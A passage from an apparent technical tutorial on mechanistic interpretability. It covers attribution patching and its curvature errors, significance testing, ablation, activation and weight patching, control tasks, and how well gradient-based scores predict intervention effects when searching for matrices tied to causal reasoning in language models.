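where F(a) is the output score with that activation set to a. If the change is small, F is close to a straight line between the two values, so

effect ≈ (a_c − a_o) · ∂F/∂a

with the gradient taken at a_o. This first-order estimate is called attribution patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it to save computation. Exact patching needs a new forward pass for every activation, whereas two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all of them.

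For a weight matrix W, the natural activation to patch is its output, xW. With x_o and x_c for the inputs in the two runs and δ for the backward error on the original prompt, the estimate is

estimate(W) = Σₜ (x_c,ₜ − x_o,ₜ) W · δₜ

Suppose that, at one token, a matrix's output changes from (2, 1) to (1, 3) and the backward error is (0.5, 0.2). The difference is (−1, 2), and the estimate is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1. The output changed a lot, but the effects of the two parts of the change on the answer nearly cancel.

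This is the earlier estimate for zeroing a matrix, except that the sign differs and the change in the input replaces the input. The sum pairs tokens from the prompts, so the prompts must have the same length or a clear alignment.

A new contrast score is the size of the estimate for the counterfactual minus the size of the estimate for the paraphrase. It still favours matrices that write the answer, and the content-only prompt is less help here. The estimate measures an effect on the answer, so if the two prompts have the same answer, even a matrix that carries the causal chain may score close to zero.

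The crossed valve prompts can avoid this problem. The researcher can patch from "stayed shut, did it stay silent?" into "was opened, did it ring?", both of which have the answer "Yes". Patching a matrix that only writes the answer should have almost no effect. But if a matrix's output carries the fact that the valve stayed shut, patching it should push the answer towards "No", because the question is still whether the alarm rang. Patching only at tokens before the question avoids copying the word "silent" as well.

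With 224 matrices, a researcher may not need an estimate. Exact patching on 100 stories requires 22,400 short forward passes, which takes little compute even for a model with 8 billion parameters. Estimates become valuable when the candidates are single heads, neurons or tokens. For example, scoring each matrix separately at 30 tokens on the same stories would require 672,000 passes.

### When the estimate fails

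The estimate leaves out the curvature of F. With d = a_c − a_o, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

error = ½ dᵀHd + remainder

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of F with respect to the activation. The remainder grows with the cube of the size of d, so the estimate is worst for large changes. This agrees with Nanda's experience that it works fairly well for small activations such as the output of one head, and badly for the whole residual stream.

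Most of the error comes from the layers after the component rather than from the component's own nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the full network was between 2 and 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 7% to 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task.

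Such errors can change a shortlist. In GPT-2 small, an attention head that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest true effect on the Mary and John task. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a top-ten list would have missed it. Adding the ½ dᵀHd term, which takes one more backward pass, moved the head up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also use this term as a warning sign. Their reliability score is |½ dᵀHd| divided by the size of the estimate, and for this head it was 1.32, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. In tests on Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. The correction can also increase the error when d is large. On the Mary and John task in the same model, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and splitting the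 change into five smaller steps reduced it to 18%.

First-order estimates can miss the effect of query and key matrices, because these matrices affect the answer through attention weights, which can saturate. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens whose attention scores differ by 7. The first token gets a weight of 0.999, and the derivative of that weight with respect to the difference is only 0.0009. If the counterfactual changes the difference to −7, the weight falls to 0.001, a change of −0.998. The first-order estimate of that change is −14 × 0.0009, or about −0.013. *AtP* (2024) reports saturated attention as one of two classes of failure in which attribution patching gives false negatives.

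How much this matters in practice depends on what one patches. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching whole hidden states kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, so little of that effect depended on changes in attention. The paper also reports that gradients from the midpoint between the two runs gave a good estimate at the position where the model produces its answer. In the two-token example, however, the midpoint gradient would give −3.5, which is too large instead of too small. Averaging the gradient along the whole path gives the right answer but takes more computation.

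Estimates can also be too high. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the score changed quickly at first as an activation moved towards its value in the other run, then levelled off. A straight line with the initial slope therefore overshoots, and across all the connections tested, the estimates were on average about twice the true effects.

Nanda points out that false negatives do more harm than false positives in a shortlist, because later tests can remove an unimportant component but won't restore one that never made the list. Checking only the top of the ranking by exact patching doesn't find important components that were wrongly ranked low. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure a sample of components from all parts of the ranking and use the errors they find to correct the remaining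 estimates. This works because many errors on a single prompt have the same sign, and the same components tend to be wrong in the same way across prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, the correction reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates.

Even a perfect estimate for each matrix wouldn't give the effect of changing several at once, because joint patches add interaction terms between components.

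### Why finding influential components is not enough

One objection to ranking neurons or matrices by activation difference times gradient is that some components of any large network, even a random one, affect the output more than others. Sorting by gradient will find these components, so it is unsurprising that patching the top few changes the answer.

One reply is that a steep gradient isn't enough for a high score, because the gradient is multiplied by the change in activation. A neuron scores zero if its activation is the same in both prompts, or if the change in its activation doesn't affect the answer. The list is therefore specific to the difference between the prompts.

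The reply is correct, but it answers only part of the objection. Since the product estimates the effect of patching, components at the top of the list should have larger effects than randomly chosen ones by construction, because most random components have products near zero. A harder test is whether the ranking predicts something that didn't go into it, for example that a matrix matters for inferring that the tank filled but not for recalling what a tank is. Before that test, several simpler checks can show whether the ranking contains more than noise.

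### Shuffled labels and untrained models

Shuffling the labels shows what the scores would look like if the counterfactual and the paraphrase had the same effect. For each story, the researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the two labels, then recomputes the whole ranking. A swap reverses the sign of that story's contrast, so real differences tend to average out. After K shuffles, the p-value for a matrix is

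p = (1 + number of shuffles with a score at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this formula to test whether two models represent the same items in similar ways. Adding one to both the number of matching shuffles and the total number of shuffles prevents a p-value of exactly zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify. If four of 999 shuffles match the real score, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

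A low p-value shows that the two kinds of edit affect the matrix differently, but not why. In the example, the layer 27 matrix would pass easily because the counterfactual changes the answer and the paraphrase doesn't. A counterfactual edit that replaces more words than the paraphrase could also produce a low p-value. Shuffling the labels of the content-only version and the paraphrase is a better test, since neither changes the answer.

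Running the method on an untrained model checks for patterns that come from the architecture or the prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this as a formal test. The researcher replaces all the weights with random ones, applies the same method, and repeats this many times with new random weights. The p-value formula is the same, with untrained models in place of shuffles, so reaching p = 0.05 takes at least 19 untrained models.

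An untrained transformer still mixes information between tokens, so it will respond to the size and position of an edit. If its late MLP matrices also score highest, reasoning isn't needed to explain that part of the result. However, filtering for questions the model answers correctly isn't useful with an untrained model, and its gradients may have a very different scale, so the comparison should use ranks or scores relative to the spread within each model. If the trained model's ranking differs from the untrained model's, that shows only that the ranking depends on training. The same difference could appear in a model that had learned English grammar but nothing about causes.

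### Allowing for hundreds of comparisons

Testing many matrices produces false positives. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests at a significance level of 0.05, which would produce three false positives on average if there were no real effects. Under the same conditions, testing 224 matrices would produce about 11, so all of the top ten could be false positives.

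The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/224, or about 0.0002. It limits the chance of even one false positive. A less strict alternative is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the matrices selected. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 · k / 224

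and selects the first k matrices. To select ten, the tenth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.0022. A shortlist can tolerate a few false positives, so this procedure suits it better. The number of shuffles has to be large enough for either correction: with 999, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which can never pass Bonferroni. With 9,999 shuffles it can.

These corrections don't cover the choices a researcher makes during the analysis, such as the type of distance, the token to compare, and how many layers to keep. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows how much these choices can matter. Four attention heads that stood out in ablation tests all ranked among the top 38 of 192 heads on a measure of text copying, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.0013. When each shuffle could also use the best of three measures and three cut-offs, the probability rose to 0.0133, which is still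 below 0.05, but a weaker result might not have stayed below that threshold. For the matrix ranking, each shuffle should likewise repeat every choice the researcher made after seeing the data.

### Whether the list holds up on other stories

The highest score tends to be an overestimate, because a matrix is more likely to rank first when noise has raised its score. Suppose all 224 matrices have a true contrast of zero and each measured score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest score will typically be about 0.14. Computing the contrast again on the templates and topics set aside earlier removes this bias. In this example, the top matrix's score would fall to around zero.

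Confidence intervals show which differences in rank could be due to chance. In the four-matrix example, suppose there are 100 stories and the difference in contrast between layers 14 and 20 has a standard deviation of 0.20 across stories. The average difference of 0.03 then has a standard error of 0.02 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.07. Because this interval includes zero, the data don't establish which matrix should rank higher. If many stories share a template, the interval is too narrow, and the researcher should recalculate it by resampling whole templates.

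A related check is to draw many samples of stories with replacement, rebuild the list for each, and measure how much the lists overlap. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two top-ten lists with seven matrices in common have an index of 7/13, or 0.54. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 224 matrices would share fewer than one on average.

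Some instability comes from the models themselves. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that scores in GPT-2 small varied from one input to another even when they were computed with exact interventions rather than gradient estimates. When scores are averaged over a limited sample and a cut-off is applied, small fluctuations can produce different lists. Stability also depends on the estimator. In *Demystifying Variance*, a new way of scoring connections produced lists that were at least as stable as those from a standard gradient method, and often more so, and that reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well.

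Because a cut-off exaggerates small differences, reporting how often each matrix makes the list is more informative than publishing a single top ten. A matrix that appears in 95% of the samples is a better candidate than one that appears in 40%, even if both were in the original list. But a score can be wrong even when it is stable across samples. With three prompts, the layer 27 matrix would probably come first in nearly every sample, so the resampling should use the contrast with the answer fixed.

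## Testing the shortlist by changing the model

A high contrast score means that a matrix's gradient responds more to causal content than to wording, but not that the model's answers depend on the matrix. Testing that requires changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on its answers. Ablation tests whether the model needs the matrix. Activation patching tests whether the matrix's output carries the difference between two prompts, and weight patching tests whether the causal reasoning ability lies in the matrix's own parameters or the matrix only passes on results computed elsewhere. These tests should all use the templates and topics that the researcher set aside before computing the scores.

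### Ablation

To ablate one matrix W, the researcher takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the held-out causal questions, and record its accuracy and the logit difference F.
2. Run it again, but replace W's output at every token with another vector and let the later layers recompute.
3. Compare the two runs.

The replacement can be zero, W's average output over many prompts, or W's output on the counterfactual prompt. This choice can decide the result. Suppose a matrix contributes 10.5 to F when the valve was opened and 9.5 when it stayed shut, and the rest of the model contributes −10 in both cases:

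| Replacement | F, valve opened | F, valve shut | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −0.5 | Yes, No |
| Zero | −10 | −10 | No, No |
| Average (10) | 0 | 0 | Undecided |
| Counterfactual | −0.5 | 0.5 | No, Yes |

Zeroing the matrix's output removes the difference between the two stories, but also the 10 units they share. If the matrix contributes those units to every yes/no question, the model may also answer "No" to "Is Paris in France?". Replacing the output with the average removes only the difference. Replacing it with the counterfactual output swaps the two answers, which is the clearest sign that the matrix's output distinguishes the stories.

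The information an average removes also depends on the prompts used to compute it. An average over valve stories, half with the valve open and half with it shut, removes the state of the valve but keeps the fact that the prompt is a yes/no question about a tank. An average over ordinary web text removes both.

In a model without bias terms, zeroing also can't show which matrix in a block matters, because the seven zero ablations in a layer give only three different results. The MLP block multiplies its gate and up vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(0) is 0, so zeroing the gate, up or down matrix makes the block add nothing. Zeroing the value or output matrix removes the whole attention update. Zeroing the query or key matrix makes every head spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can see.

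### Activation patching

Ablation with a counterfactual replacement is already a form of activation patching: the researcher stores W's output at each token in one run and copies it into the other. A useful measure is the share of the difference between the two prompts that the patch transfers. For a patch from the opened prompt into the shut one,

recovery = (F_patched − F_shut) / (F_opened − F_shut)

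If F is 4 for the opened prompt and −2 for the shut prompt, and the patch raises the shut prompt's score to 1, the recovery is 0.5.

Copying W's output from the opened prompt into the shut one tests whether it is enough to bring back the "Yes", while copying the other way tests whether the original "Yes" depends on it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend doing both, because a component can be enough to change the answer without being necessary for it. "Enough" here means enough with the rest of the model intact, and the rest still does most of the computation.

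A matrix that only writes the answer can have a recovery close to 1, so exact patching needs the crossed prompts too. Patching also can't show where a difference began, since a matrix's output can differ between two prompts only because its input differs.

### Why a failed ablation does not rule a matrix out

A matrix can pass the patching test and fail the ablation test. Khemais (2026) shows why in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, using a simplified model in which the answer score is the sum of each component's contribution. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, while removing it changes the score by its contribution on the current prompt. Either change can be large while the other is small.

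Suppose two matrices each contribute 1 to F when the valve was opened and −0.5 when it stayed shut, and nothing else contributes. The scores are 2 and −1. Patching either matrix from the opened prompt into the shut one raises the score from −1 to 0.5 and changes the answer to "Yes". Ablating either one raises it to −0.5, so the answer remains "No". Someone who relied on single ablations would conclude that the model needs neither matrix, even though the two together produce the whole score.

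In this example, nothing in the network reacts to the ablation. In real models, other components often seem to compensate for an ablated one. Khemais cites the Hydra effect, a finding that later layers partly compensate when an attention layer is removed. When this happens, the measured effect of the ablation is smaller than the component's normal contribution.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most of this apparent repair is a counterweight that operates all the time. Suppose one matrix adds 3 to the score and a later one always subtracts a third of whatever the first adds, for a total of 2. Ablating the first matrix lowers the total to 0. The loss is 2 rather than 3 because the later matrix also stops subtracting 1, which looks like repair. If a later component always subtracts the same fraction, its response should follow a straight line as the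 strength of the signal varies. In four models judging factual statements, 68 of 81 directions in later components followed such a line.

Whichever explanation is right, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a matrix is unimportant. Ablating matrices together is more informative. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups, meaning components that matter little until the main ones are gone. For a component u and a set S that the researcher has already removed, the score is

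backup score = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S in place

If ablating a matrix lowers F by 0.1 normally and by 1.5 with the shortlist removed, its backup score is the difference, 1.4. Subtracting the usual effect means that a matrix doesn't score highly just because it is always important. With a shortlist of ten and 100 stories, testing the other 214 matrices takes 21,400 forward passes with the shortlist removed and another 21,400 with it in place. The test could also find matrices that the gradient ranking missed.

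### Why a successful ablation is not enough

An ablation can lower accuracy on causal questions by causing general damage, which is harm to something that nearly every task needs, such as recognising words or keeping hidden states within their normal range. Accuracy alone can't distinguish general damage from a loss of causal reasoning, but the pattern of errors sometimes can.

Khemais's theory predicts which errors to expect if an ablation removes only the computation that distinguishes two cases. Suppose F is 3 for the opened valve and −2 for the shut one, and the ablation removes the entire difference by lowering the first score by 2.5 and raising the second by 2.5. Both scores become 0.5, the average of the originals, and the model answers "Yes" to both questions. Khemais calls this conditional collapse. The model treats one case as if it were the other, so it gets one kind of question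 right and makes a predictable mistake on the other kind.

Khemais tested this on small transformers that had learned to look up a key in a list of three key–value pairs. Markers indicated whether the displayed key was the real one or first had to be decoded using a fixed substitution. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP block changed the answer in 85% of cases. Removing a few directions from that block's weights still left 57% of the coded questions correct, another case of a component that is enough but not strictly needed. More importantly, 99.3% of all answers to the coded questions were either correct or what the network would get by skipping the decoding. The network could still look up keys, so the ablation had mainly removed the trigger for decoding.

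This check doesn't work on the valve question as written, because with only two possible answers, the wrong answer is the same whether the ablation removed only the valve's influence or damaged the model more generally. A better question would have several options, such as whether the alarm rang, the lamp lit, the gate opened or the fan started, with the opened valve leading to the alarm and the shut valve to the lamp. When the correct answer is the alarm, the errors should fall on the lamp if the ablation removed only the valve's influence, and spread over all the wrong options if it caused general damage.

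Even predictable errors can be misleading. In another of Khemais's networks, ablating one attention head made the network treat 93% of the plain keys as coded. Ablating the MLP in the same layer as well reversed the mistake, and the network treated 97.7% of the coded keys as plain. This larger ablation shifted the scores for both kinds of key by 6.3 in the same direction, more than the 4.2 that separated their average from zero. Replacing a component with its average over balanced pairs avoids most of this shared shift, at least where contributions simply add up.

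The theory is only a rough guide to trained networks. Its conditions guaranteed a collapse in 10% of the cases tested, but a collapse happened in 44.5%. Khemais also withdrew a numerical threshold for where the theory applies, because it failed on new combinations of components. All the networks were small and their tasks were artificial. The results support using errors as a diagnostic, but a clean pattern of errors doesn't prove that an ablation was specific.

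### Weight patching

Ablation and activation patching can both pick out a matrix that only passes on what earlier matrices computed. Weight patching addresses this by comparing two models with the same architecture, one of which is better at the ability:

1. Give the same prompt to the weaker and the stronger model, and measure the difference in some score.
2. Copy one component's weights from the stronger model into the weaker one, and leave everything else unchanged.
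3. Run the patched model on the same prompt, and calculate what share of the difference it closes.

If the weaker model scores 0.2, the stronger one 0.8 and the patched one 0.35, the component closes 0.15/0.6, or 25%, of the difference.

Some algebra shows how this separates a source from a relay. Let a matrix have input x_b and weights W_b in the weaker (base) model, and x_t and W_t in the stronger (trained) one. Copying its output from the stronger model changes the output by

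x_t W_t − x_b W_b = (x_t − x_b) W_t + x_b (W_t − W_b)

The first term on the right comes from earlier layers, and the second from the matrix's own weights. Activation patching between the models includes both terms, while weight patching includes only the second. The second term is zero if training never changed the matrix, no matter how much information passes through it.

In each pair, Sun and colleagues used a base model as the weaker model and its instruction-tuned version as the stronger one. Most of their analysis concerns Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They patched single attention heads and single MLP neurons rather than whole matrices. For each neuron, they copied its columns in the gate and up matrices and its row in the down matrix. For each head, they copied only the query and output weights, because several heads share key and value weights in many recent models,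 which isn't a problem when searching over whole matrices.

Sun and colleagues used instructions such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. These affect a whole response, so the logit of one token is a poor score. They instead ran the tuned model with and without the instruction and averaged the differences between the hidden states at one layer to get a direction. They then scored a model by how similar its hidden state was to this direction. They chose the layer where adding the direction to the base model best restored the behaviour. Only six tasks from their test set gave a direction that worked well enough, so the results apply to instructions that a single direction can largely control.

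For the capitals task, activation patching between the models picked out mainly heads and neurons in the middle layers, and weight patching picked out mainly neurons in early layers. The two lists had little in common. Sun and colleagues then ablated the top components in the tuned model and, separately, restored them in the base model by copying in their tuned weights:

| Components | Ablated in the tuned model | Restored in the base model | Suggested role |
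|---|---|---|---|
| Early neurons, from weight patching | Large loss | Large recovery | Hold the change made by training |
| Middle-layer heads, from activation patching | Large loss | Little recovery | Gather and route the signal |
| Late neurons | Large loss | Large recovery | Turn the signal into output |

The heads show why ablation alone can mislead. The tuned model depends on them, but their weights can't recreate the signal in a model that lacks it. They also attend much more to the instruction's words than random heads do, which fits a routing role.

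As further support, Sun and colleagues traced which earlier neurons supply the 20 top-ranked heads. On average, 34–37% of the traced neurons were also on the weight-patching list, far above chance. The tracing score uses the same weight changes and the same direction in the hidden state as weight patching, so this overlap is not independent confirmation.

Their test across tasks is more convincing. They restored the 2,000 top early neurons for one instruction and tested the model on all six instructions. Recovery was usually strongest on the instruction used to select the neurons, so the neurons weren't simply making the base model better at everything.

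Scoring neurons using only the gate weights or only the up weights identified many of the same neurons as using all three matrices. Using only the down weights did much worse. This comparison is directly relevant to ranking matrices. For these instructions, training seems to have mattered more for what activates a neuron than for what the neuron writes to the residual stream.

Patching every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest. A gradient estimate took less than half a minute and found 49–80% of the same top 1,000 neurons. The 224 whole matrices are few enough to test exactly, as with activation patching.

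Sun and colleagues also used their scores to merge models trained for different purposes, and achieved the best average in three of four combinations. This is weaker evidence about where the ability lies, because one merged model scored 54.0% on the instruction test, while the instruction model that went into it scored 35.5%. Preserving the right components can't fully explain that gain.

Using weight patching to study causal reasoning would require a suitable pair of models. One candidate is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct before and after training on CausalFlip questions with written reasoning steps, which raised its accuracy. However, weight patching finds what the training changed, so if the original model could already follow causal chains but rarely did, the top matrices might only switch that ability on.

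A low score doesn't rule a matrix out here either. Suppose training changes an early matrix to produce a signal and a later one to use it. Patching only the later matrix does nothing, because the base model never produces the signal. The researcher has to patch both matrices together to see their effect.

### Controls

The best comparison for a shortlisted matrix is a randomly chosen matrix of the same size at about the same depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, an MLP matrix has 14 times as many entries as a key matrix, so ablating it could do more harm simply because it is larger. Depth matters because damage in an early layer affects every later layer. For the down matrix in layer 20, suitable controls are the down matrices in layers 17–19 and 21–23. Six controls can't give a p-value below 1/7, or 0.14, but the researcher can also test the whole shortlist against thousands of random sets with the same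 mix of sizes and depths.

Another control is an equally difficult task without causal content. For the valve story, it could be "The valve is listed above the tank, and the tank is listed above the alarm. Is the valve listed above the alarm?" This also requires two steps and uses the same nouns. The two sets of questions should match in length, in the model's accuracy and in the size of its logit differences. Matching accuracy alone isn't enough, because an answer with a logit difference of 0.5 is far easier to flip than one with a difference of 5.

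To check fluency, the researcher measures the model's average loss on ordinary text, which rises as its predictions get worse. The invented results below show how the controls work together:

| Ablated matrix | Causal questions | Non-causal chains | Simple facts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 98% | 2.50 |
| Layer 14, attention output | 68% | 87% | 97% | 2.52 |
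| Layer 20, MLP down | 66% | 69% | 96% | 2.55 |
| Layer 2, MLP down | 52% | 51% | 55% | 6.10 |
| Matched random matrices (average) | 88% | 88% | 97% | 2.53 |

Changing the layer 2 matrix causes the largest drop on causal questions, but the model then does badly at almost everything. The layer 20 matrix seems to be used for two-step reasoning in general. It may well help the model answer causal questions, but it isn't specific to them. Only the layer 14 matrix affects causal questions much more than the other tasks.

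Paraphrases provide a control for patching, because copying a matrix's output from the paraphrased prompt into the original should leave the answer almost unchanged. If a patch from the counterfactual lowers F from 4 to 1 and a patch from the paraphrase lowers it to 1.5, most of the effect comes from mixing two runs rather than from the causal content. The researcher should also repeat each ablation on reworded questions. If a matrix matters for one wording but not another, the result reflects the wording rather than causal reasoning.

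### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that claims about the insides of models often go further than the experiments behind them support. Sometimes the experiment is the wrong kind, as when researchers conclude from a correlation that a component causes a behaviour. In other cases the experiment is the right kind, but its results fit several explanations. They compare this second problem to having two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will.

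In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the strength of the wording with that of the method. Of the claims they could score, 53.5% used wording that suggests more than the method supports, such as "encodes", "stores" and "the circuit". The share fell to 47.0% when they excluded cases that rested only on conventional phrasing. Language models did the classification, and seven of them agreed only moderately. Joshi and colleagues caution that the study measures wording and is not evidence that the findings are unreliable.

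Some of their classifications are also debatable. They put "this component is necessary" on Pearl's counterfactual level, and say an ablation can't establish claims at that level without a model of what stays fixed. But if the claim is only that the answer to a particular prompt would have been different without the matrix, running the network with and without it shows whether that is true, because the network itself determines what stays fixed. Their objection is stronger against claims about concepts, such as that a matrix represents the state of the valve, because running the network doesn't show which concept the matrix's vectors stand for.

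For a search for matrices, the claims and the evidence they need are:

| Claim about a matrix | Evidence it needs | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| "Responds differently" | The counterfactual changes its gradient more than a paraphrase of equal size does, with the answer held fixed, on held-out stories | The matrix inherits the difference from earlier layers, or the difference never affects the answer |
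| "Is needed" | Ablation with an average or counterfactual replacement lowers accuracy more than ablating matched random matrices does, and fluency survives | The matrix serves many tasks |
| "Is enough" | Copying its output from the original into the counterfactual run restores the original answer, and copying from a paraphrase changes little | The matrix relays a signal or writes the answer |
| "Is specific to causal reasoning" | Its ablation and patching effects are much larger on causal questions than on non-causal ones of equal difficulty | The control task lacks some other skill that the causal questions require |
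| "Stores the ability" | Copying its weights into a weaker model restores correct answers on new causal stories but not on control tasks | Training only switched on an ability that lies elsewhere |

The claim in one row doesn't necessarily include the claims in the rows above it. In the example of two matrices that can substitute for each other, the output of either is enough to change the answer, but neither is necessary on its own.

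Calling a shortlist "the causal reasoning matrices" makes the further claim that no other set would pass the same tests. A researcher can test this by excluding the shortlisted matrices and searching the remaining 214 for a second set that passes. If there is one, the model's causal answers can be changed through either set.

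## How well the scores predict what interventions show

A score that takes little compute is useful if the components it ranks highly tend to be the ones whose removal or replacement changes the model's answers. Several studies have compared such scores with the measured effects of interventions. None tested the contrast score on the gradients of original, counterfactual and paraphrased prompts, so the evidence comes from related scores: gradient size, the attribution patching estimate, and the difference in activation between two kinds of text.

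Most of the comparisons use a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and a few very large values can dominate it. Spearman correlation, written ρ, uses only the ranks. If d is the difference between a component's ranks on two lists of n components, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation ρ is 1 if the two orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. A swap at the bottom of the list lowers ρ as much as a swap at the top, although a shortlist depends only on the top.

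### Estimated and exact patching effects

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports some of the best results for a score that takes little compute. It compared attribution patching with exact patching for the attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The Pearson correlation was 0.98, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.60. The 20 heads with the largest estimates still included 19 of the 20 with the largest exact effects, and the overlap was 91% for the top 150. The Spearman correlation is probably lower because thousands of heads have effects near zero and their order is mostly noise, which does no harm when the scores are used to choose a shortlist.

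Agreement varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) made the same comparison for the layers of two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In GR00T N1.7, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 and the Spearman correlation was 0.97. In π0.5, the estimates failed to capture the size of the effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, an earlier paper, scored the connections between components. A straight line through the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects. Even so, the estimates were better for finding circuits than an established search method that relied on exact patching.

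Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily fix a bad estimate, because errors that recur across prompts don't average out. In a GPT-2 example from Zhang and colleagues, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On a fact-completion task, corrections learned from a few prompts with exactly measured effects cut the error in average effects by 75–79%. Zhang and Wang's stepwise curvature correction, which doesn't require exact measurements, reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

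### Gradient size and ablation

Gradient size alone is a cruder score than attribution patching. Ye (2026) tested it in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* on small transformers with 16 attention heads and four MLP blocks. Ye trained them from scratch to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Each component's score was the Frobenius norm of its loss gradient divided by the square root of its number of weights. Its importance was the accuracy the model lost when Ye replaced the component's output with its average or with zero.

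Ye also looked for components whose two ranks differed by at least six places out of 20. "Hidden Heroes" rank much higher by ablation than by gradient, and "Gradient Bloats" rank much higher by gradient. The table gives averages over nine models for reversing and ten for sorting, except in the third row:

| | Reversing | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, average as replacement | 0.72 | 0.27 |
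| Rank correlation, zero as replacement | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Lowest correlation in a single model | 0.59 | −0.18 |
| Accuracy lost without the top two Heroes | 36.4 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy lost without the top two Bloats | 10.1 points | 25.4 points |

Ye describes the gradient as inversely predictive in the model where the correlation is −0.18, but a gradient ranking with no predictive value could easily produce that figure. With only 20 components, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation beyond ±0.45 about one time in 20. The average correlation of 0.27 over ten models is clearly above zero.

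The last two rows show that on reversing, the components that the gradient undervalued did matter more. On sorting, where the correlation was poor, removing the two Bloats did more damage than removing the two Heroes, although the results varied widely between models. Ye attributes this to redundancy. Removing a single Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8. In one model, removing them singly slightly raised accuracy, but removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero. The Bloats can apparently substitute for one another, even though all of them are active and have large gradients.

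Ye puts the joint loss at 14 times what the single ablations predict, but this figure divides the joint loss by the loss from ablating just one component. The sorting models had 3.5 overvalued heads on average. If the joint ablation covered all of them, their single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that sum. This is still a large interaction, and it means the correlation was low because single ablation missed components that mattered as a group, which the gradient had identified.

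Redundancy doesn't always produce large gradients, since a saturated route has a gradient of zero. Gradients also varied with depth on sorting, where the average norm was 0.172 in the second layer and 0.052 in the last, so some of the misranking could come from depth alone. Ranking components within each layer would remove that effect.

These are toy models, and Ye leaves open whether the pattern holds in pretrained language models. The score also doesn't compare prompts. A matrix with a large gradient on every prompt can have a contrast score of zero, so the sorting results are weak evidence about the contrast score's accuracy.

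### Units that respond to a contrast

Neuroscientists find specialised brain areas by comparing activity during two tasks that differ in one respect. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. To find units for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think), they compared ten stories about a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph. For mathematics, they compared 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones.

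For each unit, meaning one entry in a layer's output, they computed a t-score: the difference between the unit's average activations on the two kinds of text, divided by the standard error of that difference. They then set 1% of the units to zero, choosing those with the highest t-scores, those with the lowest, or a random selection, and ran six tests of theory of mind and mathematics.

Zeroing the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop than the two controls did. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, zeroing the lowest-scoring units did significantly more harm than zeroing the top or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, zeroing the units found with sums did more harm than zeroing those found with belief stories.

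The units that Jamaa and colleagues misleadingly call the least activated have the most negative t-scores, which means they responded more strongly to the control text. For mathematics, that text was easy sums, so it isn't surprising that a model needs these units for mathematics. Most of the random units probably have scores near zero because the contrast doesn't affect them, which makes them the cleaner comparison. The top units showed no significant advantage in that comparison either.

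This design made the contrast unlikely to succeed. With ten stories on each side, the t-scores are noisy, and in a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, the top 1% contains 1,311 units even if every difference is noise. Hard sums also use larger numbers, so the units could be responding to the digits, and there was no paraphrase to control for this. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that when researchers select units by contrast and zero them, the damage may come from outlier neurons, regardless of what those neurons do for the task.

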